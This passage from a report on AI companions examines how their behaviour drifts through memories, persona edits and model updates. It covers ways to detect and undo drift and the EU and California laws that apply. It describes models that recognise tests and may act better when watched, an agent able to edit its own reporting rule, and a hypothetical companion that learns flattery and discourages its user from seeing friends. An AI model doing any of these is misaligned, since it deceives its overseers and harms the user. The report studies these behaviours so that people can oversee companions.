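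Researchers can avoid the privacy problem by studying invented relationships. Venkit, Prabhakar and colleagues did this in July 2026 with ANCHOR, a test of whether companions keep their character over a long relationship. As Behnam and colleagues describe it, ANCHOR has 2,008 generated conversations, 27 personas and three memory arrangements. Accuracy on how the relationship had developed over time was 44.4%, and recall of the user's state was close to chance with all three arrangements. If these results carry over to real products, asking a companion whether it has changed would be nearly useless, because it would have a poor record of what the relationship was like before.

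When researchers invent the conversations, they know the correct answers. But Behnam and colleagues point out that in dialogues written to test memory, nearly every message depends on the past, while real users' messages seldom do. *CompanionBench* started from real companion conversations with identifying details removed, but acknowledges that disclosure cannot go as deep in 20 turns as in a longer relationship. A maker could use artificial histories to compare new versions before release, but these would not show how forty notes about Dana's sister had affected Dana's own companion.

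### Finding the part that changed

After a maker confirms that a companion has changed, an AI judge cannot reliably identify the cause by reading the companion's replies. In *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?*, AI judges had fair to substantial agreement on whether a failure was drift, but their agreement on the mechanism behind it was little better than chance (kappa between 0.00 and 0.09). The researchers conclude that the test itself has to isolate the cause by changing one thing at a time.

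If the maker has saved the old parts, it can combine them with the new ones and run the same probes on each combination. Suppose Dana's companion scored 8 out of 10 for candour in January and 3 in June, after a change of model, an edit to the persona file and six months of new memories. The invented results below show what the maker might find.

| Model | Persona file | Memory | Candour |
|---|---|---|---|
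| January | January | January | 8 |
| June | January | January | 7 |
| January | June | January | 8 |
| January | January | June | 6 |
| June | January | June | 3 |
| June | June | June | 3 |

The new persona file makes no difference. The new model alone lowers the score by one point and the new memories alone lower it by two, but together they lower it by five, so two of the lost points come from the way the new model uses those memories. A maker that tested the new model with an empty memory would have found only one of the five lost points.

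A companion's behaviour may change because of wording that nobody thinks of as part of its character. Behnam and colleagues found that when they labelled the same earlier messages "memories" instead of "earlier messages", models referred to them more often, by 10 to 14 percentage points, including in replies that didn't need them. An engineer who tidied up the template that joins a companion's persona file and memories could therefore make it mention a user's divorce more often, even when it isn't relevant. To discover this from saved copies, the maker would need to have kept the template as well as the model, persona file and memories.

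### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can repeat probes too, as long as they can query the model. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou gave the same tasks to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found large differences on some of them. Their study drew attention to how much a service can change under the same name. But comparing answers to a set of tasks takes many queries, and researchers have since developed tests that need fewer queries and look only for signs that the model has changed.

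*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) uses the probabilities that some services report for each possible next token. These can shift before the wording of an answer does, and requesting a single token costs very little. The researchers checked 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months, comparing the latest 24 samples from each with the previous 24. Each endpoint was a connection to a particular model at a particular provider.

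With more than half a million comparisons, a 5% threshold would have produced over 25,000 false alarms. The researchers therefore reported a change only when the difference was at least 12 standard deviations above that endpoint's recent average and large in absolute terms. They concluded that undisclosed changes were pervasive, both in models with public weights and in closed ones. They had no independent record of what the providers had done, though they wrote to some of them about suspected changes.

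Many services don't report token probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) introduces B3IT, a test that needs only the output text. It first searches for border inputs, which are prompts for which the model gives two possible next tokens almost equal probability. Small changes to the model are easier to detect on these prompts at a low temperature, the setting that controls how random the output is. If one token's internal score exceeds the other's by d, the ratio of their probabilities at temperature T is e^(d/T). When d is 0, each token appears half the time. If an update raises d to 0.05, the favoured token appears about 51% of the time at a temperature of 1, a change nobody would notice. At a temperature of 0.01, it appears more than 99% of the time. On a set of models with small, known changes, B3IT was about as accurate as methods that use probabilities, at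 a thirtieth of the cost of the next best text-only method.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes how an outsider can check whether a service is running the model its provider claims. The tester compares the service with a reference copy that the tester controls. For each prompt, the tester gets one reply from the service and many from the copy, scores them all and notes where the service's reply ranks. If the two models are the same, every rank is equally likely, so a cluster of ranks at one end is evidence of a difference. The test can detect retraining, hidden instructions, a compressed version or a complete replacement. Because a provider might swap the model for only some requests, the test prompts have to look like ordinary traffic.

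These tests would be most useful to a companion maker that rents its model. It could check its supplier every hour and rerun its own probes whenever the model seemed to have changed. A user would find the tests harder to use because the app adds instructions and memories she can't see and rarely lets her set the temperature. No reference copy exists for a private model like Nomi's. A positive result also shows only that something in the service has changed, and the change might be a harmless way to save on computing costs. If the model stays the same while Dana's memories accumulate, a test of the model won't detect any change.

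Outsiders have to talk to the finished product to test it. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) did this with Replika, using AI models to play users over 1,674 exchanges. Simulated users can also drift, which could look like a change in the companion, so the researchers had a separate program check each simulated user's line before it was sent. The program had 25.5% of the lines rewritten, and its decisions matched those of human raters 93% of the time on a sample of 100 lines. These figures describe the simulated users, not Replika's behaviour. But an outsider who repeated such conversations every month, keeping the program and the simulated users the same, would have a baseline that did not depend on the maker.

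A single user could try a simpler version. If Dana thinks her companion has changed, she could create another with the same traits and backstory and ask both the same questions. If the new one is as candid as hers used to be, her companion's memories are the more likely cause. If both flatter her, the model or the maker's instructions may have changed. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the two companions might be running on different models. Replika, for example, is always testing several and might assign each companion to a different one.

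### When a model recognises the test

Most of these methods assume that a companion responds to a probe as it would to a real user, but models can often distinguish the two. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, two judges rated how likely the researchers' own probes were to come from a test, and the average score was 6 out of 7. Requests for harmful help looked the most artificial, and questions about the model's own interests looked the least artificial.

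The researchers also counted how often the models mentioned being tested in their written reasoning. The original model did so on 11% to 15% of probes, as did versions given extra training on medical material. After training on risky financial advice, the figure was 34%. It reached 75% when the prompt contained 100 harmful examples, and in that condition the researchers found no drift. The examples may have had no effect on the model's behaviour, or they may have made the test so obvious that the model behaved well because of it. The count can't show which explanation is right, and the researchers call it exploratory because they chose the final list of words to look for after seeing the data.

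There is also some evidence that recognising a test did not distort the results. Among the 30 questions about the model's interests, those that looked more like tests did not show more or less drift than the others. But this covers only one type of question, and a model might recognise a test without mentioning it.

If a companion does behave differently when it recognises a test, the test would make it look more stable than it is. Dana's companion might give a careful answer about her sister in the maker's monthly test, then go back to taking Dana's side that evening. A maker can reduce this risk by writing probes in the style of the user's ordinary messages and placing them at a natural point in a copied conversation. The most convincing probes would be Dana's own past messages, so better tests would probably require access to more of her private conversations.

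## What oversight is possible when makers cannot predict future behaviour?

A test of Dana's companion describes it only as it was on the day of the test. Her next conversation may add a memory, and nobody knows what she will say in it. But several kinds of oversight don't depend on predicting the companion's behaviour. Some people argue that mathematics makes it impossible to know what an AI system will do. They rely on a real theorem, but it rules out less than they think.

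### What the mathematics rules out

Rice's theorem, from 1953, shows that for any behaviour that some programs show and others don't, no single procedure can correctly determine whether every program behaves that way. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) points out that the theorem covers only behaviour. A procedure can check some properties of a program's text, such as whether its description has at most 100 states.

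Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, describes a gatekeeper who must reject any program that would ever "open the safe", meaning take some forbidden action. A program might search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and open the safe if it finds one. Mathematicians know of no such number below 4 × 10¹⁸, but nobody has proved that none exists. To clear this program, the gatekeeper would have to settle that open problem. A gatekeeper who could clear every safe program of this kind could also tell which computations never finish, and Alan Turing showed that no procedure can do that. Monitoring cannot clear every safe program either, although it can show that a program has opened the safe.

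The theorem rules out a procedure that works for every program, but developers may still be able to prove something about a particular program, especially one they wrote with the proof in mind. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) concludes that developers should build guarantees in from the start, because they cannot add them to an arbitrary system afterwards. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) had already argued that developers will face systems that nobody designed for verification. It puts the chance of this at 91%, based on attendance at AI conferences, which is weak evidence. Still, the argument applies well to companions, because nobody trained the language models inside them to be easy to prove things about.

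Even so, a maker that has saved the model, the context and the random choices can find out what a companion will say by running it. Rice's theorem does not prevent this, because a reply has a maximum length. But the maker cannot test every possible message, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ messages of 100 tokens. It is also harder to tell whether a companion is discouraging Dana from seeing her friends than whether a safe has been opened, because the former depends on what her friends are like and what she wants.

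The larger obstacle is that the companion's future behaviour depends on its user. In the update rule θ′ = f(θ, τ, r), the maker chooses f and can save θ, but τ and r will come from conversations that have not happened yet. The companion also influences those conversations. Sengupta (2026) explains in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* that most mathematical guarantees about learning assume data that the learner did not produce. These guarantees no longer apply to a system that helps produce its own data, although the system may still behave well.

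Makers can instead limit what changes, control who approves it, and make mistakes easier to notice and reverse.

| Safeguard | Routes of change it mainly addresses | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing some parts | Persona file, tools, weights | New memories that change how fixed text works |
| Separating proposal from approval | Persona file, tools, anything users share | Memory entries too numerous to review |
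| Testing each change | Retraining, new models, persona edits | Effects that depend on later conversations |
| Releasing to few users first | Retraining, new models, new memory rules | Drift in one user's companion |
| Halting at preset readings | All routes | Faults that nobody measures |
| Keeping versions | Persona file, memory, weights | Effects on the user's life |
| A record and an undo button for users | Persona file, memory | Changes that the user likes |

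### Fixing what may not change

The simplest safeguard is to deny the software write access to certain parts, such as the companion's limits or the program that tests it. In OpenClaw's template, the agent could edit the file that contained the rule about reporting edits. A maker could instead store such rules where the agent cannot edit them and have the app add them to every context.

The software can still make changes that a program can recognise as harmless. Pérez-Acle shows that a gatekeeper needs only a checkable list that includes everything it must allow and nothing it must refuse, so it doesn't have to classify every program correctly. A companion maker might let the software choose a nickname, a favourite song or a preferred length of reply from set options, and hold back anything written in free text. But such a list rejects many harmless changes. On complete sets of tiny model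 programs, Pérez-Acle's simplest safety rule accepted 71.9% of the safe programs with three states, but only 47.3% of those with five.

A maker that wants rules it can check should write some of them about steps the software must visibly take, such as saving a copy before making its first change. A log can show that the app did this, and nothing that happens later can undo that fact. A rule that a companion must *never* isolate its user can't be confirmed this way, because the companion could still break it after the log ends.

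Makers also have a statistical reason to set limits early. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) proves that a self-modifying system keeps a standard guarantee, that what it learns from examples will carry over to new cases, only if everything it could turn itself into stays within a fixed bound on complexity. The result is about learning accurately, so a companion could meet the condition and still learn to flatter.

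A fixed rule to be honest may still lose influence once it sits among forty notes about how much Dana dislikes criticism, just as a persona file may lose influence in a long conversation.

### Letting the software propose but not approve

*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for running AI agents that work over many sessions. The system, also called L3M, stores each agent's files in Git, a program that keeps every version of a file. A persona consists of three text files, which hold working instructions, a personality and lasting memories. When an agent takes on a persona, it gets a separate copy that it can edit freely. L3M has no permission it can give an agent to write to the shared original. Only a command from a human can publish a change there.

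In one example, an agent reads the logs of two others that share a "reviewer" persona and drafts improvements to it. A person compares the draft with the current version and publishes it. The two agents can then pull the new version into their own copies, and any new reviewer starts from it. The approval step keeps one agent's bad changes from spreading automatically to the rest.

This safeguard does not protect the agent that made the change, because L3M adds an agent's own copy to that agent's instructions the next time it starts. If Dana's companion ran on L3M, it could rewrite "candid" as "on Dana's side first" and act on the new wording the next day, without anyone's approval. That edit would affect Dana but not other users. A companion maker would need a stricter version, in which the software could edit some lines of its own copy but only propose changes to the rest.

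L3M also shows how developers can prove things about a particular program, which Rice's theorem allows. Its developers wrote it in Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs about code, and proved, for instance, that no agent can grant permissions to itself. The proofs cover what an agent's tools can do, but not whether the agent uses them well. A companion does most of its good and harm through what it says to a person, and Eisenach and colleagues acknowledge that the model's words are "a channel no token touches", where a token is one of the permissions that L3M issues.

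Another model can approve changes in place of a person. In *HarnessEvolve* (2026), one agent proposes edits and an isolated second agent rejects those that copy test answers into the files or add too many examples. This is cheaper than human approval and stops the first agent from approving its own edits. However, if both models are biased towards flattery, separating them will not help much.

### Accepting a change only on statistical evidence

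Before approving a change, a maker can compare the old and new versions on the same tests. Chance alone can raise the average score, so a rule that keeps any change with a higher average can approve changes that improve nothing. *Masked Erosion* (2026) calculates that if two versions are identical and tie with probability π, this rule accepts the new one with probability (1 − π)/2. If they tie 10% of the time, that probability is 45%.

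Rejecting any version that fails a test the old one passed doesn't work either, because a maker with this rule would often reject a companion that hadn't changed. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) reran tasks that an agent had solved on every attempt, and with nothing changed, the agent failed 25.9% of them. After memory updates that had passed the study's checks, it failed only 9.5%.

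*SAGE* (2026) instead compares the two versions item by item, counts losses more heavily than gains, and keeps the old version unless the gains are reliable. It lowered the rate of regressions in 19 of 20 combinations of tests and models, and matched the ordinary rule in the other. With DeepSeek-V4 on one mathematics test, the rate fell from 36.5% to zero.

The clearest statement of what such a test can guarantee comes from Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*. The name refers to a 2003 design for a program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the rewrite was useful. Wu and colleagues ask for statistical evidence instead of proof. In one version of their test, X is the new version's score minus the old version's on a fresh test case, and lies between −1 and 1. The software starts with a stake of 1 and after each case updates it:

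stake ← stake × (1 + λX)

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1 that staff fix beforehand. If the change brings no improvement on average, the stake does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. The maker therefore accepts the change only if the stake reaches 1/α. With λ = 0.25 and α = 0.025, the stake has to reach 40, which takes 17 clear wins in a row. A clear loss cuts the stake by a quarter.

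A companion might propose hundreds of changes, and each test is another chance of an error. The maker can divide a total error budget, δ, among the attempts:

αₖ = δ / [k(k + 1)]

These levels add up to no more than δ however many attempts there are. If δ is 5%, the first attempt gets 2.5% and the tenth about 0.05%. The probability of *ever* accepting a change that isn't an improvement is then at most 5%, provided that several assumptions hold:

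- The measure of improvement stays the same throughout.
- Each test uses fresh cases that represent the situations the maker cares about.
- The software cannot alter the test, see the cases in advance or reset the error budget.
- The version that goes live is exactly the one that passed.

The first two conditions are the hardest for a companion to meet. If the measure is users' approval, the method can approve, with high confidence, an update that makes the companion more flattering. The test cases also have to represent Dana's future conversations, which the update itself may change. Sengupta's system uses a similar test, with a frozen model and a logged decision for each change, but whether its combined guarantees hold in this situation is unproven. The guarantee also puts no limit on the worst outcomes, so an update that improves the average can still cause a rare disaster.

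Gathering the evidence also takes many comparisons. Wu and colleagues simulated 2,000 runs of 40 rounds in which software adjusted the settings of a numerical method. Accepting whatever did better in a quick trial led to at least one useless or harmful change in 76.5% of the runs. Their method accepted no such changes and ended with slightly better settings, but it needed about 8.9 times as many comparisons. A simpler rule that tested each change at the 5% level, with no shared error budget, did just as well with fewer comparisons than their method. When the task demanded more accurate answers, relying on the quick trial led to no mistakes either.

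A strict test will also reject good changes. In a separate calculation with at most 512 comparisons, a modest but real improvement passed 28.7% of the time at the 5% level and 4.6% of the time at the stricter level applied to a tenth attempt. Sengupta left the test for edits out of live trials on programming tasks because it took too long.

Memory entries may need a different kind of test, because a note can be right in one situation and harmful in another. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) describes a system in which an agent states when a new rule should apply. The system then tests the rule for benefit, for failures in borderline cases and for damage to older abilities. A rule about filling in both dates for a round-trip flight passed, with no failures in 16 borderline cases. The system classified another rule as useful but too broad. For a companion's note such as "Dana feels supported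 when I take her side", the borderline cases might include a quarrel in which Dana is clearly wrong.

*Masked Erosion* describes how safeguards can disappear one at a time despite careful testing. Suppose a line in the persona file and a filter on replies both stop a companion from encouraging isolation. Removing the line changes no test result, because the filter still works. If a later update weakens the filter, no working safeguard is left. A maker can guard against this by switching off each safeguard in turn during testing to check that the other works alone.

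### Releasing to a few users first, and deciding when to stop

Makers can release a change that passes its tests to a small group before everyone gets it. This suits retraining and new models, which affect many people at once. If a change harms one user in 1,000, a group of 1,000 has a 63% chance of including at least one person it harms, and a group of 3,000 has a 95% chance. But someone still has to notice the harm. When OpenAI tried its flattering GPT-4o update with a small number of users, they liked it.

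The first group also has to use the new version for long enough. A companion may need months to collect the notes that make it harmful, so a two-week trial could end before any harm appears. A longer trial, however, delays any improvement for everyone else. When a companion's behaviour drifts because of its own memories, there is no release to stage. The maker can stage only the rule that writes the memories, by giving a new rule to a few users and following their companions for several months.

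A maker also needs to decide in advance which results would trigger a halt, because staff who have worked on an update for months can usually explain away a bad one. The halting rule should name the measurement, the level that triggers a halt, what the software then does and who can restart it. Suppose a companion suggests staying at home in 2% of test conversations about a social invitation. Each month, the maker runs 50 such conversations on a copy and calls a halt if five or more contain the suggestion. An unchanged companion would trip the rule in about 0.3% of monthly checks, and one whose rate had risen to 20% would trip it in 98%. A rise to only 6% would trip it in about 18%, so a slow change could continue for some time before the maker caught it.

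Even a monthly false-alarm rate of 0.3% would produce about 3,000 false alarms a month among a million users. A halt should therefore disrupt the relationship as little as possible. The app could stop saving new memories and persona edits while the companion keeps talking. Shutting the companion down would cause many users the kind of loss that Replika's users described, often because of a false alarm.

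Tallam argues that reviews must be frequent enough to keep pace with the deepest part of the system that is changing, even if another part is easier to read. Checking the persona file once a month is of little use if the maker retrains the model every night. Tallam also warns that if reviewers watch only one part, a system under pressure to please may come to produce the same effect through another part.

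### Keeping versions and letting users undo changes

A maker that saves versions of a companion can restore an earlier one even if it doesn't understand what went wrong. It has to save the memories as well as the persona file, because in Tallam's experiment about two-thirds of a change remained when only the persona file was restored. The maker also needs the old model, which an outside supplier may have withdrawn.

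L3M can restore several parts of an agent together. Before an agent changes a file, L3M saves the previous contents. When someone rewinds the agent to an earlier point, L3M restores the files, including the agent's persona copy and lasting memories, and leaves the later conversation out of what the model reads. The full history stays in a log that staff can still examine. The saved contents last only until Git clears out old data, so a maker that wanted to undo a year of drift would have to arrange to keep them. L3M also can't take back anything that has left the machine, such as a message to another service.

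Rewinding Dana's companion by three months would erase its record of her new job along with the harmful notes. A more selective method would store the origin of each note: the messages it came from, the version of the persona file in use and any earlier notes that influenced it. If staff withdrew a bad edit to the persona file, they could find the notes the companion wrote while that edit was in effect, keep the plain facts and review the interpretations. This takes more storage, and someone has to decide which notes are plain facts. It also means keeping private conversations longer, including some that a user may have wanted to delete.

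Users can do some of the oversight themselves if the app shows them what changed. A useful entry would be specific: "On 4 April, I started suggesting quiet evenings more often, because of these three conversations. Keep or undo?" Such a record would help Dana tell drift from a company update. It could also give her false confidence, since neither she nor the maker can tell from reading a note how much it affects the replies. If she likes being flattered, she will keep a change that makes the companion more flattering. The undo button must not override the maker's fixed limits, or she could use it to bring back the flattery each time the company corrected it.

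### A companion that discourages its user from seeing friends

Suppose that in March Dana tells her companion that a party wore her out. The companion says she deserves some quiet, and she taps the heart button. The app stores the note "Dana finds her friends draining". In April, the software proposes a new line for the persona file: "Protect Dana's quiet evenings." By June, when Dana mentions an invitation, the companion often suggests that she stay in and talk to it instead.

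The maker could not have predicted this in January, because the party had not happened. But it could have set a fixed rule that the companion must not compete with a user's friends for her time. "Protect Dana's quiet evenings" doesn't obviously break that rule, so comparing the two might not reveal a conflict. A separate program could check each reply before Dana sees it and ask the model to rewrite any that discourage her from meeting people. The program would miss some of these replies and object to others that were good advice. If Dana says that a friend keeps pressing her to drink, for example, the companion may be right to advise her to stay away that evening, but the program might still ask for a rewrite.

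The proposed line is free text, so a stricter version of L3M's approval rule would require a person to review it. A reviewer who saw only those four words would probably approve them, so the proposal should come with the notes that led to it and with test results for the companion before and after the edit. If the current copy suggested staying at home in one of 50 conversations about invitations and the edited copy did so in nine, the reviewer would have a good reason to refuse.

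Refusing the line leaves the March note in place, and that note may produce the same behaviour more slowly. A check on new memories could have caught the note, because Dana described one party and the note generalised to all her friends. The app could instead store "Dana was tired after the party on 12 March" and let that memory fade. Releasing new versions to a few users first would help here only if the same note-writing rule had produced similar notes for other people in an earlier trial.

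If the maker missed all of this, the monthly test might halt further changes in June. Staff could then run the saved model, persona file and memories in different combinations to find the cause. If the cause is the note and a dozen later ones that build on it, they could remove those thirteen, keep the memories of the new job and her mother's illness, and test the companion again before turning its memory back on.

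The company would also have to tell Dana, who may have enjoyed the quiet evenings. A message might say that her companion had started to discourage her from going out, that the company had corrected this, and that the rest of its information about her was intact. The fixed rule limits only what the companion urges her to do, so she can still stay at home every night. She can also ask the company to show her which notes it removed. The correction can't bring back the invitations she turned down in May, so catching the problem a month earlier is worth some false alarms.

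### Can people really approve all this?

Eisenach and colleagues observe that human attention is the one resource in such systems that doesn't grow with computing power. If a million companions each proposed one edit a week and a reviewer spent a minute on each, the company would need more than 400 full-time reviewers. Reviewing individual memories would take many times that number.

L3M reduces the review load by leaving some actions unreviewed. An agent can act freely if L3M can undo the action or if a person has already limited what the action can affect. Other actions go to a reviewing model, which can object or suggest a safer method, and a person gets involved only if the two models still disagree. In a test on 37 programming tasks, 2.4% of the reviewed actions reached a person. At that rate, ten reviewers could handle the million edits. The reviewing model raised the number of model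 calls by about 85% but made no clear difference to how many tasks the agent completed.

That 2.4% may not apply to companions. The reviewed actions were computer commands, and people agree more easily on whether a command is dangerous than on whether a sentence will isolate someone. L3M's idea of a reversible action also does not suit companions well. Deleting a note returns the companion's memory to its earlier state, but it does not repair a friendship that faded while the note was there. A maker should judge how reversible a change is by its likely effect on the user, and have a person review edits about the user's family, friends or health even when the file is easy to restore.

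Reviewers may also tire. If one edit in 1,000 is harmful, someone who checks 480 a day will see about one every two days, and approving everything will be right 99.9% of the time. L3M's test can't show how people would cope with this, because it used a preset yes or no instead of a human reviewer. A maker could find out by adding known harmful edits to the queue and counting how many its reviewers catch. It could also group similar proposals, so that one careful decision covers a thousand companions that propose to "protect quiet evenings". A wrong decision would then affect all thousand, so grouped proposals deserve the most time.

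Together, these controls could leave users with a dull companion that never grows. Users have complained about repetitive characters as well as changed ones, and a strict statistical test will block many changes that people would have liked. A maker can relax the controls where mistakes matter little, such as jokes, shared stories and opinions about films, and keep them strict for honesty and the user's other relationships. This division will sometimes be wrong because the categories overlap. For example, a joke the companion shares with Dana about her sister also expresses a view of her sister.

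Freezing the whole companion would not even keep Dana safe, because she would keep changing. If it stopped learning in the week her mother died, it would still treat her as newly bereaved years later.

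## What does the law require of companions that keep changing?

None of the laws described below requires makers to stop a companion from changing after release. Some require makers to assess a product before selling it and again after certain changes, which suits planned updates better than gradual drift with no specific date. Others impose duties for as long as the service runs, or make the maker pay compensation if the product harms somebody.

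### The EU rules written for software that changes

The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Its definition of an AI system, in the European Commission's online copy of *Article 3*, covers software that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". Because of the word "may", the Act covers companions whether or not they learn, and learning does not by itself create any duties.

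The Act's main rules on later change apply only to systems it classifies as high-risk. Before selling one, the provider (the company that offers it under its own name) must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets requirements on matters such as risk management, human oversight and accuracy. The provider must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan for in the first assessment and that either affects whether the system meets the requirements or alters its intended purpose.

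Under the Commission's *Article 43*, a change to a system that keeps learning does not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance and recorded it in the technical documentation. *Recital 128*, one of the Act's explanatory notes, adds that the provider must have assessed such changes from the start.

If a high-risk system keeps learning, Article 15 of the Act requires its developers to reduce, as far as possible, the risk of "feedback loops", in which biased outputs influence later inputs. The note about Dana's sister created such a loop.

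How much the exception allows depends on how the provider describes the expected changes. If a maker wrote only that its companion "adapts to the user", almost any change would fit. A more useful description would set a testable limit, for instance that in at least eight out of ten test conversations, the companion must still disagree with a user who is clearly wrong. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think-tank paper from a series that received support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, notes that providers can choose strategically how broadly to define the first assessment.

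Updates from suppliers complicate matters further. In one of CERRE's examples, a vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside a recruiting tool with a newer version. Whether this is a substantial modification depends on whether the first assessment anticipated it. In another, a planned update makes a hospital's risk-scoring system more accurate. A second system, which uses those scores to decide when to raise an alarm, may then work less well although nobody has changed it. A companion could also work less well after its supplier improves the model it runs on.

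### Would a companion count as high-risk?

Most companions sold for friendship probably would not count as high-risk. The Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas, such as employment, education and law enforcement, and companionship is not among them. But the list includes emotion recognition, which the Act defines as inferring people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. A companion designed to detect sadness in a user's voice might therefore be high-risk, but responding to the typed words "I'm sad" would not by itself make it so.

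A companion can also be high-risk under the Act if it is a product, such as a medical device or toy, that EU safety law requires an outside body to assess. A companion sold as a treatment for depression could qualify.

The purpose that counts is the one the provider states in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. Suppose a maker sells a companion for entertainment, and over a year of conversations it starts to act as one user's therapist. Its stated purpose has not changed, so the change in behaviour alone might not make it high-risk. CERRE identifies a similar gap for AI agents, arguing that the Act's rule on changes of purpose does not suit systems whose purpose emerges from their own behaviour rather than from anybody's decision.

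The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, also postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, unless it is meant for public authorities. Accumulating memories would probably not count as a change of design, but replacing the model might. A maker that redesigned an old companion to stop its behaviour drifting could therefore lose an exemption that it might have kept by letting the drift continue.

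The Act's requirement to monitor a product after release also applies to high-risk systems. An explanatory note in *CHAPTER IX*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's copy of the relevant part of the Act, gives continued learning as a reason for this monitoring. The makers of most companions have no such duty under the Act, even though their products may learn more from users than many high-risk systems do.

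### What applies to every companion in the EU

Since 2 August 2026, providers of AI systems that talk to people have had to design them so that users know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) state that providers must keep users informed throughout the system's lifecycle. The law firm William Fry (2026) notes that the duty also covers systems already on the market. If a companion's persona drifted until it claimed to be human, the provider would still have to make sure users knew it was AI. But the duty does not require the provider to tell Dana that her companion has become less candid.

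Since February 2025, the Act has also banned systems that use deceptive or purposefully manipulative techniques to distort people's behaviour in a way that causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. The ban applies to a system's effects as well as its objectives, and to its use as well as its sale, so it can cover behaviour that appears later. A separate ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. It is less clear whether flattery that a companion learned by accident would count as "purposefully manipulative", and a few declined invitations might not amount to significant harm.

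From 2 December 2026, the Act will also ban AI systems that make child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider that never intended its system to make such material can break the rule if the material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. Under the explanatory notes, providers should also correct misuse they observe or that people report. Legislators could apply the same approach to companions that isolate their users, because it does not require makers to predict every fault before release.

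| AI Act rule | Does it cover a typical text companion? | Does it cover later change? |
|---|---|---|
| Telling users that it is AI | Yes | Yes, but only as regards this information |
| Bans on harmful manipulation | Yes | Yes, if the harm is serious enough |
| Ban on non-consensual intimate images | Yes, if it can make images | Yes, including reported misuse |
| New assessment after a substantial modification | Usually not | Yes, except for changes planned in advance |
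| Control of feedback loops | Usually not | Yes |

### When a companion becomes harmful months after sale

The EU's new law on defective products, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), deals more directly with a companion that changes. It treats software as a product and holds the manufacturer liable for harm caused by a defect, even if the manufacturer was not careless. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* (2024), the law applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Member states have until that date to write it into national law.

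Suppose Dana lives in the EU and subscribes to a companion first released in January 2027. She has a history of depression. In the first weeks, the companion suggests that she call her doctor when she feels worse, and she gives those replies a thumbs-down. The app stores a note that medical advice upsets her. By June the companion only soothes her. In September she goes into hospital after weeks of worsening symptoms, which she described to the companion every night.

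Dana would first have to show damage that the directive covers. It covers medically recognised harm to psychological health, so her depression getting worse could qualify if a doctor confirmed it, but losing touch with her sister would not.

She would then have to show that the companion was defective, meaning that it did not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court must consider how the companion's ability to keep learning affects its safety. The original 2022 proposal, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495*, mentioned only a product's ability "to continue to learn after deployment". The final version also covers the ability to acquire new features. An explanatory note states that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable if that behaviour causes harm, so it would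 be a weak defence for the manufacturer to say that it did not intend the behaviour.

A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. Even if the companion was safe when Dana subscribed in January, the maker cannot use this defence if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within its control. A company has control as long as it can supply updates, and the maker of an online companion usually can. No court has yet decided whether a note that the app wrote about Dana counts as part of the software for this purpose.

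A stronger defence might be that the companion only gave bad advice, since the directive does not treat information as a product. In 2021, under the previous law, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a newspaper was not a defective product even though a reader was injured by following its incorrect health tip. Dana could answer that her complaint is about a faulty process that learned to withhold medical advice, not the content of one reply. That argument seems reasonable but is untested.

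The maker could also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time, although member states can restrict this defence. That argument would be hard to sustain here because Shao and colleagues had already published tests in which biased memories led models to reassure a patient who needed urgent care.

Dana's greatest difficulty may be proving the cause, since her depression might have worsened anyway. The directive lets a court order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, which could include logs, saved versions and test results. If the maker does not comply, the court presumes the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and Dana shows her claim is likely. The law-firm note Product Law Perspective (2026) points out that a maker cannot avoid liability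 through its terms of service.

The case would be harder if the companion had been on the market since 2024, because the old rules generally apply to products released before the deadline. A later update could bring the companion under the new directive if the change was large enough to make it legally a new product, but it is unclear how courts will apply this test to services that change every week.

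### State laws and federal action in the United States

California's companion law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. Operators may not let a companion chatbot talk to users unless they maintain a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm and for referring people at risk to crisis services. An update that disabled the protocol could therefore break the law. At least every three hours, operators must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

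From July 2027, operators must also report how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous year. These figures could help operators detect some kinds of drift. If referrals fell by 90% while the number of users stayed the same, the operator would have reason to check whether the companion had stopped recognising distress. But a companion could become more flattering or possessive without affecting the count. An earlier version of the bill would have restricted reward techniques that encourage people to keep using a companion, but legislators removed that restriction.

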